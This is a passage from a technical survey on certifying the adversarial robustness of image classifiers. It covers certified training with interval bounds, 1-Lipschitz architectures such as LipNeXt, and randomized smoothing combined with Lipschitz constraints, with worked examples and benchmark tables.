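For networks that have had only adversarial training, complete verifiers run out of time before certifying predictions, as happened with the MNIST network in the first section. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN also verified none of the first ten images in time on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet.

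### Training a network to fit its certifier

Certified training addresses this by including the bounds in the training objective. Ideally, training would minimise the worst-case loss, which is the highest loss that any perturbation in the ball can cause. Computing this exactly at every training step is impractical, so both adversarial and certified training minimise a bound on it. Adversarial training minimises the loss on an adversarial example, which is a lower bound, while certified training minimises the loss computed from verified bounds on the scores, which is an upper bound.

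Gowal and colleagues used IBP for the upper bound. They set the right class's score to its lowest possible value and every other score to its highest, and computed the usual classification loss from these pessimistic scores. The full objective is

κ · (loss on the clean image) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the pessimistic scores).

Training starts with κ = 1 and a radius of zero, then gradually lowers κ to 0.5 and raises the radius to its target. The gradual increase in the radius was necessary in the reported experiments.

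The resulting networks suited IBP so well that its loose bounds became almost exact. On MNIST at radius 0.3, IBP alone certified 91.8% of test images, and the much slower exact solver certified 92.0%. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, where IBP certified 44% and the solver 50%.

IBP training lowers ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, an IBP-trained network classified 16% of clean images correctly, compared with 51% for the same architecture after standard training. The example network helps explain the loss. Its interval bound is loose because x2 has opposite signs in the two hidden neurons. The simpler network 2.5 − 2·max(0, x1) has no such cancellation, and intervals give its exact minimum on the square, 0.5, which is also the original network's minimum. But the simpler network ignores x2, so the two can predict different classes. At (0, 3), the original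 outputs −0.5 and the simpler one 2.5. Training on interval bounds penalises weights whose effects partly cancel, even when they are needed to fit the data. *CTBENCH* reports that certifiably trained networks have sparser activations, which is one sign of this simplification.

### Between adversarial and interval losses

The most successful recent methods use training losses that lie between the two extremes.

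- **SABR**, from 2023, finds an adversarial example and applies IBP only to a small box around it. The box's half-width is a fraction λ of ε, and its centre is shifted if necessary to keep the box inside the ball.
- **CC-IBP**, from 2024, mixes the margins, taking (1 − α) times the margin under attack plus α times the interval bound on the margin, and computes the loss from the result.
- **MTL-IBP**, also from 2024, computes the two losses separately and takes (1 − α) times the adversarial loss plus α times the IBP loss.

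This α is a mixing weight, unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN. Setting α or λ to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives IBP training.

For the example network at the origin with ε = 1, the attack finds the point (1, 0), where the margin is 0.5, while the interval bound is −1.5. With λ = 0.25, SABR applies IBP to a box of half-width 0.25 centred at (0.75, 0). In that box, each hidden neuron is at most 1.25 and f is at least 0. The loss for a margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)).

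| Training method | Margin used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| SABR, λ = 0.25 | 0 | 0.69 |
| CC-IBP, α = 0.25 | 0 | 0.69 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.25 | 0.5 and −1.5 | 0.78 |
| IBP | −1.5 | 1.70 |

These intermediate losses are not guaranteed to be upper bounds on the worst-case loss. An attack can miss the worst perturbation, and SABR's small box may not contain it. The certificates remain valid because a complete verifier checks the trained network and does not use the training loss.

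The best mixing weights are usually much smaller than in this example. Melis and colleagues varied α from 0.0005 to 0.05 on Tiny-ImageNet, using a loss similar to MTL-IBP's. As α fell, accuracy on clean images and under attack rose steadily. Certified accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply once the interval term was too weak to keep the network verifiable.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

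Most evidence suggests that interval bounds are better for training than CROWN's, even though CROWN's are usually much tighter. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues found that IBP training gave lower verified error than a rival method built on linear relaxations for most datasets and radii. The one exception was CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Melis and colleagues describe the advantage of intervals over tighter relaxations as consistent.

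They report two explanations from earlier work. Jovanović and colleagues attribute the problem to optimisation, because tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. CROWN's rule for choosing the lower slope can cause such a discontinuity. For a neuron with l = −1, if a tiny weight change moves u from 0.99 to 1.01, the slope jumps from 0 to 1 and the lower line's smallest value drops from 0 to −1. Interval bounds change continuously with the weights, so training with them avoids such jumps.

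Mao and colleagues found that IBP training produces networks on which interval bounds are nearly tight, while training with other relaxations does not. During training, it therefore matters less that a bound is tight for an arbitrary network than that it pushes the network toward a form that is easy to bound.

Tight bounds are still useful after training, when complete verifiers use them to certify images that interval bounds cannot. Some training methods also combine the two. CROWN-IBP, for example, uses interval bounds for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the output, then shifts toward interval bounds alone as training proceeds.

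### Results from 2026

Melis and colleagues proposed AD-CERT, which keeps the IBP half of MTL-IBP's loss but replaces the adversarial half with a distillation term. The teacher is an adversarially trained network of the same architecture, and the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives the clean image, even when the student's own input is attacked. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, AD-CERT's certified accuracy was on average 0.37 percentage points above the best earlier result for a ReLU network.

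Kaulen and colleagues obtained larger gains just by tuning existing methods. They argue that a single reported accuracy can mislead, because each method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. To find each method's best trade-offs, they ran 300 automated training trials per method and benchmark. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR improved on its best published results by more than one percentage point in both accuracies. CROWN-IBP gained nearly six points of ordinary accuracy, partly because they restored the gradual reduction of κ that later work had dropped. AD-CERT's advantage is smaller than SABR's gain from tuning, so it is unclear how much of that advantage comes from the new loss.

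At the smaller radii, 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on Tiny-ImageNet, SABR tended to do best when ordinary accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP gave the strongest certified accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, all four methods that Kaulen and colleagues compared, including plain IBP from 2018, achieved some of the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. They conclude that progress at this radius has been marginal since IBP training began.

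Even these figures are probably optimistic, because Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set, as is common in the field. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments using a held-out fifth of the training images for tuning, the trade-offs were worse in every case.

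## How 1-Lipschitz networks certify a prediction

The design of a 1-Lipschitz network limits how fast its outputs can change, so one forward pass gives both the prediction and a certified radius. Certified training instead shapes a network so that a separate program can bound its outputs.

A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance d moves its output by at most L × d. Distances in this section are L2 unless stated otherwise.

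### The margin certificate

Suppose a two-class classifier predicts by the sign of f(x), where f is L-Lipschitz. A perturbation δ changes f by at most L‖δ‖, so the sign cannot flip while L‖δ‖ is below |f(x)|. The certified radius is therefore |f(x)|/L.

With more classes, the network returns a list of scores, and L applies to the whole list. A perturbation δ adds to the scores a vector v of length at most L‖δ‖. The gap between the winner and a rival changes by the difference between two entries of v. That difference is at most √2 times the length of v, which happens when the two entries are equal and opposite and all others are zero. The prediction therefore holds as long as √2·L‖δ‖ is below the margin, which gives

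radius = margin / (√2·L).

Bounding each score separately would give a radius of only margin/(2L), because it assumes both scores can change by the full L‖δ‖ at once. For a 1-Lipschitz network whose two highest scores are 1.0 and 0.7, the margin is 0.3 and the radius is 0.21. This certifies the prediction at 36/255 (0.14) but not at 72/255 (0.28).

An ordinary ReLU network also has a finite L, but its exact value is unknown and usually large. Brau and colleagues compared two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. A standard 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2 that fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 100. A 1-Lipschitz network certified a radius of 0.24 around the same image.

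### The example network

The network f(x1, x2) = 2.5 − max(0, x1 + x2) − max(0, x1 − x2) multiplies its input by a matrix W with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), applies ReLU, and combines the results with the output weights (−1, −1). The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. W stretches every vector by a factor of √2, because W/√2 is orthogonal, meaning it preserves length. The output weights also have norm √2, and ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1.

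When one function feeds into another, the Lipschitz constant of the combination is at most the product of their Lipschitz constants. Here the product is √2 · 1 · √2 = 2. At the origin f is 2.5, so the certified radius is 2.5/2 = 1.25, which equals the true distance to the decision boundary.

The bound is exact because W stretches all directions equally, including the one to which the output layer is most sensitive. As a result, f changes at a rate of 2 all the way from the origin to (1.25, 0), where both neurons are active.

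The certificate is looser at some other inputs. At (−2, 0), f is again 2.5 and the certificate again 1.25, but the nearest input with a different prediction is 3.18 away, because both neurons are inactive at (−2, 0) and f is flat there. In general, a 1-Lipschitz score equals the distance to the boundary only if it falls at the maximum rate of 1 along the shortest path. Brau and colleagues call networks designed to have this property "signed distance classifiers".

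The same reasoning works for L-infinity perturbations, but each layer's norm is then its largest row sum of absolute weights. Both layers of the example have norm 2, so the product is 4 and the certified L-infinity radius is 0.625, half the true value. Interval bounds gave the same radius.

### Why the product of layer norms can be loose

Suppose one layer doubles x1 and halves x2, and the next halves x1 and doubles x2. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4. Together they return the input unchanged, so their true Lipschitz constant is 1. If a classifier applies this pair and then predicts by the sign of 2.5 − x1, its boundary is 2.5 from the origin, but the certified radius there is 2.5/4 = 0.625. Ten such pairs in a row would have a product bound of about a million.

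Dividing each layer by its norm does not help. It makes both layers 1-Lipschitz, but together they then shrink every input to a quarter of its length, which also shrinks the margins.

The Lipschitz bound for a stack of layers can be loose when the layers stretch some directions more than others. A matrix's singular values measure these stretches, and the spectral norm is the largest of them. All singular values of an orthogonal matrix are 1, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the bound for a stack of orthogonal layers stays exact at any depth. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) suspect that small looseness in each layer compounds in deep networks. This would explain why earlier networks stopped improving after about a dozen blocks, when they were still too limited to overfit CIFAR-10.

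### Activations that preserve length

Even when the weight matrices are orthogonal, the activation function between them can shorten the gradient that each layer passes back during training to update earlier layers. ReLU sets the gradient to zero for every inactive neuron. If half the neurons are inactive and the gradient is spread evenly over all neurons, its length falls by a factor of √2 at each layer, and after ten layers only 1/32 of it remains. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot make up for this with larger weights, as an unconstrained network can.

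A ReLU network whose layers are constrained to norm 1 cannot represent the absolute value, even though |x| is 1-Lipschitz. Without the constraint, a ReLU network can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1). Each weight vector has norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2, and scaling both layers to norm 1 gives |x|/2. For the constrained network to have a slope of magnitude 1 on both sides of zero, every neuron that carries the signal would have to stay active on both sides, which would make the network linear.

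Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, proposed GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges values, so it preserves the gradient's length. With groups of two, GroupSort returns the larger and smaller value of each pair and is called MinMax or MaxMin. A network can use it to compute |x| exactly. The input weights (1, −1)/√2 give x/√2 and −x/√2, sorting puts the larger one first, and the output weights (1, −1)/√2 return |x|.

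MinMax folds the plane of its two inputs along the line where they are equal. In *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021) generalised MinMax to Householder activations, which leave points on one side of a hyperplane unchanged and reflect points on the other side across it. The network learns the hyperplane's orientation.

Taking the absolute value of individual neurons is even simpler, and it is equivalent to MinMax up to a rotation. Rotating a pair of neurons by 45 degrees gives their scaled sum and difference. Taking the absolute value of the difference and rotating back gives the pair's maximum and minimum.

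### Keeping the weights orthogonal

Designers can put the constraint in the training loss, in the formula for the weights, or in the optimizer.

Parseval networks, from 2017, use a penalty. For each weight matrix W they add to the loss

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix and the squared norm is the sum of squared entries. The penalty is zero only if W is orthogonal. With a suitable step size, one gradient step on the penalty alone turns each singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2, so 0.8 becomes 0.944, then 0.995, then 0.99997. But the classification loss pulls the weights elsewhere at the same time, so they end up only close to orthogonal. The certificate must then use the layers' actual norms, and the usual way of estimating these can return too small a value, which inflates the radius.

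Parameterization avoids this by training a free matrix θ and computing the weights from it with a formula that always gives a 1-Lipschitz layer. The table lists five such formulas. In the first two, A = θ − θᵀ. In AOL, D is a diagonal matrix, and each diagonal entry is the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of θᵀθ. The last column gives the result for the θ with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), whose singular values are 1.62 and 0.62. BRO needs a θ with fewer columns than rows, so its example uses the single column (1, 1) as θ.

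| Layer | Weights computed from θ | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | Rotation by 90 degrees |
| SOC (skew orthogonal convolution) | exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | Rotation by 57 degrees |
| LOT (layer-wise orthogonal training) | θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2) | Rotation by 27 degrees |
| BRO (block reflector orthogonal) | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ | Reflection |
| AOL (almost-orthogonal layer) | θD^(−1/2) | Singular values 1 and 0.41 |

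The first four always give orthogonal matrices. SOC, for example, does so because exp(−A) is both the transpose and the inverse of exp(A). AOL needs no matrix inverse or series but guarantees only that no singular value exceeds 1. Hu and colleagues report in the LipNeXt paper that AOL layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of training, but the paper prints the formula with D⁻¹ instead of D^(−1/2). That version is not 1-Lipschitz, since for θ = I/2 it would double every vector.

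Image networks mostly use convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position. If the convolution wraps around the image's edges, a Fourier transform turns it into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency. Cayley, LOT and BRO layers apply their formulas to each of these matrices, which requires a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer, including at prediction time. SOC applies the first few terms of its series directly to the image, so it cannot store the finished weights either.

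Hu, Leino and colleagues added a formula based on the Cholesky decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation. The formula usually runs twice as fast as Cayley. They note that no theory shows any of these methods to be better than the others in general.

If the rows of the last layer are made orthogonal, changing one class's weights forces changes in all the others. Singla and colleagues require only that each row have length 1, and divide the gap between classes y and i by ‖w_y − w_i‖, the distance between their rows, instead of √2. In a 15-layer network on CIFAR-100, this raised ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by nearly five percentage points each.

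### Residual layers

A residual layer adds its input to its output, x + F(x), which makes deep networks easier to train. In general its Lipschitz constant may be as high as 1 plus that of F. CPL, the convex potential layer, stays at 1 by subtracting a particular term:

x − (2/‖θ‖²) · θᵀσ(θx + b),

where σ is ReLU and ‖θ‖ the spectral norm. The term after the minus sign is a gradient step on a convex function, and a gradient step of limited size never moves two points further apart. SLL replaces the spectral norm with the easily computed matrix D from AOL:

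x − 2θD⁻¹σ(θᵀx + b).

ReLU does not have to reduce a vector's length in these layers. With a single neuron, two inputs, θ = (1, 0) and b = 0, CPL returns (−|x1|, x2). Where x1 is negative, the neuron is inactive and the skip connection passes the input through unchanged. Where x1 is positive, the layer reflects the input, so it folds the plane as a Householder activation does.

### LipNeXt

LipNeXt, from 2026, puts the constraint in the optimizer. Its weight matrices start out orthogonal, and each update multiplies them by a small rotation. If X is the current matrix and G the gradient of the loss, the basic update is

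S = ½(XᵀG − GᵀX), then X ← X · exp(−ηS),

where η is the learning rate. S is the part of the gradient that rotates X, and the rest would make X non-orthogonal. The full optimizer also uses running averages of past gradients, as the standard optimizer Adam does.

Computing the exponential exactly at every step would be too slow. Because large models need small learning rates, the exponent is close to zero, so Hu and colleagues keep only the first two to four terms of the series after the identity, depending on the size of the step. The truncated result is not quite orthogonal. For the largest steps that use the shortest series, it can stretch a vector by about two parts in ten million, which could compound to 2% over 100,000 steps. The optimizer therefore resets every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the training data. Without the reset, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10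 at a radius of 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet found an equivalent update for convolution weights. LipNeXt therefore does not use convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a wrap-around convolution on a single channel preserves length only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and may change its sign, so LipNeXt uses shifts directly.

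The network's features form a grid of positions with a list of numbers, called channels, at each one. A LipNeXt block computes σ(MRᵀ𝒮(R(X + p)) + b), where X now stands for the features, in these steps:

1. Add a learned number p for each position, so that later layers can tell positions apart.
2. Multiply the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift a sixteenth of the channels by one position in each of the four directions. This is 𝒮.
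4. Multiply by Rᵀ and by another orthogonal matrix M, and add a bias b.
5. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leave the rest unchanged. This is σ.

Steps 1 to 4 preserve all distances, and the absolute value never increases them. After the last block, a pooling layer reduces each channel to its L2 norm over all positions, which is also 1-Lipschitz.

The shifts are the only way for information to move between positions. They replace attention, which mixes information across positions in transformers but is not Lipschitz. Without shifts, ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting all the channels also reduced it, to 79.0%, possibly because the network then lost information about where features came from. The choice of activation mattered much less. MinMax came within a percentage point of the absolute value in both ordinary and certified accuracy.

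### What 1-Lipschitz networks can represent

A 1-Lipschitz network cannot approximate a function that is steeper than 1. Its architecture determines whether it can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function.

Anil and colleagues gave a general test, a variant of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. A family of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a closed, bounded region if it meets two conditions:

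- The maximum and the minimum of any two members also belong to the family.
- For any two points, and any two target values no further apart than the points are, some member takes those values at those points.

GroupSort networks can compute maxima and minima by sorting, and Anil and colleagues used this ability to prove that they can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof constrains the weights in the L-infinity norm and does not carry over directly to L2. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) adds that the proof places no limit on the number of layers, whereas two layers are enough in the classical theorem for unconstrained networks.

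Plain ReLU networks do worse in practice as well as in theory. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) reports that ReLU networks with orthogonal weights fitted target functions less accurately than GroupSort networks, because the ReLU networks' actual Lipschitz constants ended up far below 1.

ReLU is enough in residual networks, however. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) proved in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* that networks of CPL-like layers can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. One such layer with weights (−1, 1)/√2 turns a pair of values into its maximum and minimum. Any 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function is a maximum of minima of linear functions, so a stack of these layers can reproduce it exactly. Such functions can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function arbitrarily closely.

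The theorem does not cover the networks that people train, because it leaves the norm of the input layer free and requires only that the whole network be 1-Lipschitz, while existing implementations limit the input layer's norm to 1. Brau and colleagues take the result as evidence that residual connections are sufficient for expressiveness. This goes somewhat further than Murari and colleagues, who say that their theory does not establish this for the usual implementation.

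Their second theorem constrains every layer and needs a width of only d + 3 for inputs with d values, with no limit on depth. The network keeps a copy of the input in d neurons and uses the other three to compute the linear pieces one at a time, keeping a running minimum and maximum. Both theorems concern functions with one output. For several outputs, Murari and colleagues proved only that their networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, not that the networks are themselves 1-Lipschitz. Neither theorem establishes whether training will find the right weights.

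The limits are much stricter for L-infinity perturbations. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) shows that networks with norm-bounded linear layers and activations that act on each neuron separately cannot certify a radius above 1/(2d) on a dataset whose labels are the logical OR of d inputs, each 0 or 1. The maximum of the inputs separates the classes with radius 1/2, but a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1 may change by only 1/d when one input flips. MinMax networks avoid this limit, but for some functions they need a depth proportional to d. This is one reason 1-Lipschitz networks get their best results in L2.

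### Training for a large margin

An image can be certified at radius ε only if its margin exceeds √2·L·ε. For a 1-Lipschitz network, this threshold is 0.2 at radius 36/255 and 1.41 at radius 1. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, does little to enlarge a margin that is already well above zero, so several other losses build the required margin into training.

The simplest loss subtracts an offset m, usually √2·L·ε, from the right class's score before computing cross-entropy. The loss is then low only if the right class's original score exceeds the others by more than m. The loss also divides the scores by a temperature t. Brau and colleagues note that a higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but reduces ordinary accuracy.

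GloRo (2021) adds an extra class that means "not certified". Its score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε, and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes. With scores of 1.0 and 0.7 and a 1-Lipschitz network, the extra class scores 0.9 at ε = 36/255, so the first class still wins and the prediction is certified. At 72/255 the extra class scores 1.1 and wins. GloRo computes L from the layers' norms during training instead of requiring it to be 1. Because L appears in the loss, the optimizer can reduce the loss by lowering L as well as by widening the margin.

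Two newer losses apply the margin requirement less evenly. EMMA, a 2023 loss that Hu and colleagues used for LipNeXt, adjusts the offset according to each image's current runner-up class, so it doesn't require the full radius against every class. Logit annealing, introduced with BRO in 2025, reduces the incentive to enlarge margins that are already well above the target, so the network can use its capacity on other images.

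Singla and colleagues instead subtracted a multiple of the certified radius from the loss, only for correctly classified images. Together with the Householder activation, this raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255 by 5.8 percentage points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.3 points.

Training a network to certify larger radii usually lowers its accuracy on clean images more. The certified balls around two images with different predictions cannot overlap, so their radii add up to at most the distance between the images. If the training loss targets larger radii than that, the network can certify some images only by failing to certify others. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on ImageNet separately for two radii. The largest model classified 57.0% of clean images correctly when trained for radius 36/255, and 41.0% when trained for radius 1.

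## Smoothing as a Lipschitz constraint, and methods that combine the two

A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a prediction by dividing a margin by a Lipschitz constant. Randomized smoothing does the same, although this is not obvious from the half-space argument behind Cohen and colleagues' radius. Salman and colleagues made the connection explicit in 2019 with a shorter proof of the same radius.

### A Lipschitz constant for any base network

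Let p(x) be the share of noisy copies of x that the base classifier assigns to one class, and let z(x) = Φ⁻¹(p(x)) be that share converted to standard deviations. By the lemma, z is 1/σ-Lipschitz in the L2 norm for every base network, including one whose Lipschitz constant is very large or infinite.

The proof for σ = 1 runs as follows, with φ for the standard normal density and F(x) equal to 1 where the network returns the class and 0 elsewhere:

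1. By the chain rule, the slope of z is the slope of p divided by φ(z).
2. By a result known as Stein's lemma, the slope of p in a direction u of length 1 is the average of (u·δ)·F(x + δ) over the noise δ. This identity differentiates the noise density instead of the network, so F may jump.
3. The average is largest when F equals 1 exactly where u·δ is largest. Since F must equal 1 with probability p, the worst case is the half-space where u·δ exceeds −z, and the average is then φ(z).
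4. Dividing φ(z) by φ(z) gives a slope of at most 1. For other noise levels, rescaling the input gives 1/σ.

The worst case is the same half-space as in the Neyman–Pearson argument.

Cohen and colleagues' radius follows from the margin certificate. A perturbation δ can lower the winner's score zA and raise the runner-up's score zB by at most ‖δ‖/σ each. The prediction therefore holds as long as ‖δ‖ is below (σ/2)(zA − zB), which is their formula. The divisor is 2 rather than √2 because the lemma bounds each score separately. With two classes, the separate bounds do not make the radius any smaller, because zB = −zA and the scores always move by equal and opposite amounts.

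Converting the shares with Φ⁻¹ gives a larger certified radius. The share p is Lipschitz with constant 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ, but that constant is set by the steepest case, where p is near one half. Dividing the margin pA − pB by twice the constant gives a radius of 1.25σ·(pA − pB), which can never exceed 1.25σ. With pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the certified radius is 1.23σ without the conversion and 2.33σ with it.

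### An exact score or an estimated one

For the two-input example network with σ = 0.5, the network's output and the smoothed score z both have a Lipschitz constant of 2. Their values at the origin are also close, so the certified radii are nearly equal, at 1.25 and 1.245.

The two methods differ at (−2, 0). The network's output is flat there, so its certificate is still 1.25, although the boundary is 3.18 away. The smoothed score keeps growing with distance from the boundary and reaches about 6.23, which gives a certified radius of 3.11. For a deep network, however, that score has to be estimated by sampling, and with 100,000 samples CERTIFY could return a radius of at most 1.91.

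| | 1-Lipschitz network | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Network output | Φ⁻¹ of a class's share of the vote |
| Lipschitz constant | 1, from the design of the layers | 1/σ, from the noise |
| How the operator gets the score | One forward pass, exactly | An estimate from many noisy copies |
| Main cost to accuracy | Constrained layers | Images that noise has degraded |

The error probability α, the many runs per image and the upper limit on the radius all come from estimating the score. Several groups have therefore tried to reduce the computation this takes, or to avoid estimating the score altogether.

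### Why a smoother base network needs fewer samples

The lemma does not use the base network's own smoothness. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) presents two uses for that smoothness, the first of which is to lower the sampling error.

If a function h has Lipschitz constant L, the Gaussian Poincaré inequality bounds the variance of h(x + δ) by σ²L², where δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. With σ = 0.25 and L = 0.4, the variance is at most 0.01. This bound does not apply to a hard vote, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary however gently the network's scores change. The variance of a hard vote is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the vote is 1, so an evenly split vote has a variance of 0.25.

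Delattre and colleagues therefore average the network's class probabilities instead of counting votes. The Clopper–Pearson bound applies only to counts, so they replace it with the empirical Bernstein inequality. With probability at least 1 − α, the true average is no further below the observed one than

√(2S·ln(2/α)/n) + 7·ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)),

where S is the variance of the n samples. For 10,000 samples and α = 0.001, this correction is 0.021 when S is 0.25 and 0.006 when S is 0.01. The low-variance average would need only about 1,550 samples to reach a correction of 0.021.

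The second term does not depend on the variance, so it limits the gain for confident predictions. With 100,000 samples, this term alone keeps the estimated share below 0.9998, which caps the radius at 3.57σ. Counting votes gives a radius of 3.81σ when all the votes agree.

Lower variance also has a drawback, because softer probabilities are closer together. Suppose a network gives two classes raw scores of 0.8 and 0.4. A hard vote turns them into 1 and 0. Softmax, the usual conversion, gives 0.60 and 0.40. Sparsemax, which returns the probability distribution nearest to the scores, gives 0.70 and 0.30, which preserves the gap of 0.4. Dividing the scores by a temperature before the conversion moves softmax and sparsemax closer to a hard vote or further from it.

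The resulting procedure, LVM-RS, tries the three conversions at 50 temperatures on a first batch of noisy copies of each image, keeps the combination with the largest radius, and certifies with a second batch. Delattre and colleagues tested it on an existing smoothed classifier, a diffusion denoiser followed by a vision transformer, without retraining. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, with 100,000 samples per image on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on ImageNet. Each entry is the best of three noise levels at that radius.

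| Dataset | L2 radius | Hard votes | LVM-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 58.25 | 60.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 29.91 | 32.35 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 69.57 | 69.84 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 51.55 | 53.85 |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 25.53 | 27.43 |

The time per image hardly changed on CIFAR-10 (from 7.10 to 7.11 seconds) and rose from 6.46 to 7.03 seconds on ImageNet. The gains were largest where noise splits the vote most. With σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 33% to 43%, though a designer interested in that radius would use less noise.

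Choosing a conversion for each input weakens the guarantee, however, because each conversion defines a different smoothed classifier, and these can disagree. Suppose the network gives class A a probability of 0.51 and class B 0.49 on 60% of noisy copies, and gives B a probability of 1 on the other 40%. A hard vote returns A, while averaging the probabilities returns B, by 0.69 to 0.31. The certificate covers only the classifier selected at x, and an attacker who submits a nearby image may cause the procedure to select a different one. Fixing one conversion in advance would avoid this problem but would probably lose some of the improvement.

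### Combining the two Lipschitz bounds

The second use of a smooth base network is to get a better Lipschitz constant for the smoothed one. Noise alone limits how fast the averaged scores can change, to r/(σ√π), where r is the total of the class scores (1 for ordinary probabilities). A network with Lipschitz constant L limits them to L. Delattre and colleagues proved that a classifier with both properties has a constant of at most

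L · erf(r/(2Lσ)),

where erf is the error function, a rescaled version of Φ. This is below both separate limits. The benefit is greatest when the two limits are equal, and the combined constant is then 21% lower, so the radius is about a quarter larger.

The test used CIFAR-10, a 5-Lipschitz network, and 10,000 samples for the smoothed versions. All three rows of the table use the plain margin formula without Φ⁻¹, so the smoothing row understates what smoothing can do.

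| Certificate | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant only | 40.0 | 27.2 | 9.2 | 0.004 |
| Smoothing only | 47.9 | 28.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 52.6 | 39.1 | 13.5 | 0.9 |

The combination certified the most images at every radius, but it took over 200 times as long as the deterministic certificate, and its certificates can still be wrong by chance, as with smoothing alone. LipNeXt certifies 73.2% of images at radius 0.14 with a single forward pass, so using a better 1-Lipschitz network currently helps far more than adding noise to a mediocre one.

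### What knowing the base network's constant can add

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to the converted score z, and so to Cohen and colleagues' radius. In the proof of the lemma, the worst-case network jumps from 0 to 1 at a flat boundary. The score of a network with Lipschitz constant L can rise from 0 to 1 only over a distance of at least 1/L, so the worst case becomes a ramp of that width. Noise blurs a ramp more than a step, so z changes at a rate below 1/σ and the radius grows.

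With L = 4, σ = 0.12 and 90% of the averaged score on the winning class, the radius rises from 0.154 to about 0.18. When L is very large, the ramp approaches a step and the formula gives the ordinary radius. More noise also shrinks the gain. At σ = 0.5, the same network would gain only about 1%, because the ramp is narrow compared with the noise.

The theorem is sound, but applying it requires a proven upper bound on L. Delattre and colleagues compared two ways of getting a value for L. One multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants, which gives a valid bound. The other searches by gradient ascent for the steepest change within a distance of 0.15 of an image, which gives only an estimate.

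| Network and training noise | Estimate near the image | Product of layer constants |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, a Lipschitz-constrained network, σ = 0 | 22 | 37 |
| LiResNet, σ = 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 |
| ResNet-110, an ordinary network, σ = 0 | 235 | 23 billion |
| ResNet-110, σ = 0.5 | 19 | 9.7 billion |

Training on noisy images makes both networks much smoother near the data, but for the ordinary network this is visible only in the estimated Lipschitz constant. The proven constant is nearly ten billion, too large to improve the radius measurably. For the LiResNet trained with σ = 0.5, the proven constant of 6 would still increase the radius by about 8% in the example above.

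Delattre and colleagues used the estimates in their experiments, and they describe the resulting radii as approximations that help explain a gap, not as guarantees. The search can miss the steepest direction, which makes the radius too large. It also covered only a neighbourhood of 0.15, while a typical noise vector with σ = 0.12 on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 6.6, so nearly all the noisy copies land far outside the searched region. Finally, they calculated the smoothed score's slope only at the image itself, but a certificate needs a bound on the slope throughout the ball.

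On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, these approximate radii gave an accuracy curve much closer to the accuracy under attack than the standard radii did. This supports the view that smoothed classifiers are more robust than their certificates show because real networks are smoother than the worst case. However, the attack was fairly weak and did not target the smoothed classifier directly, which probably widened the apparent gap between certified and actual robustness.

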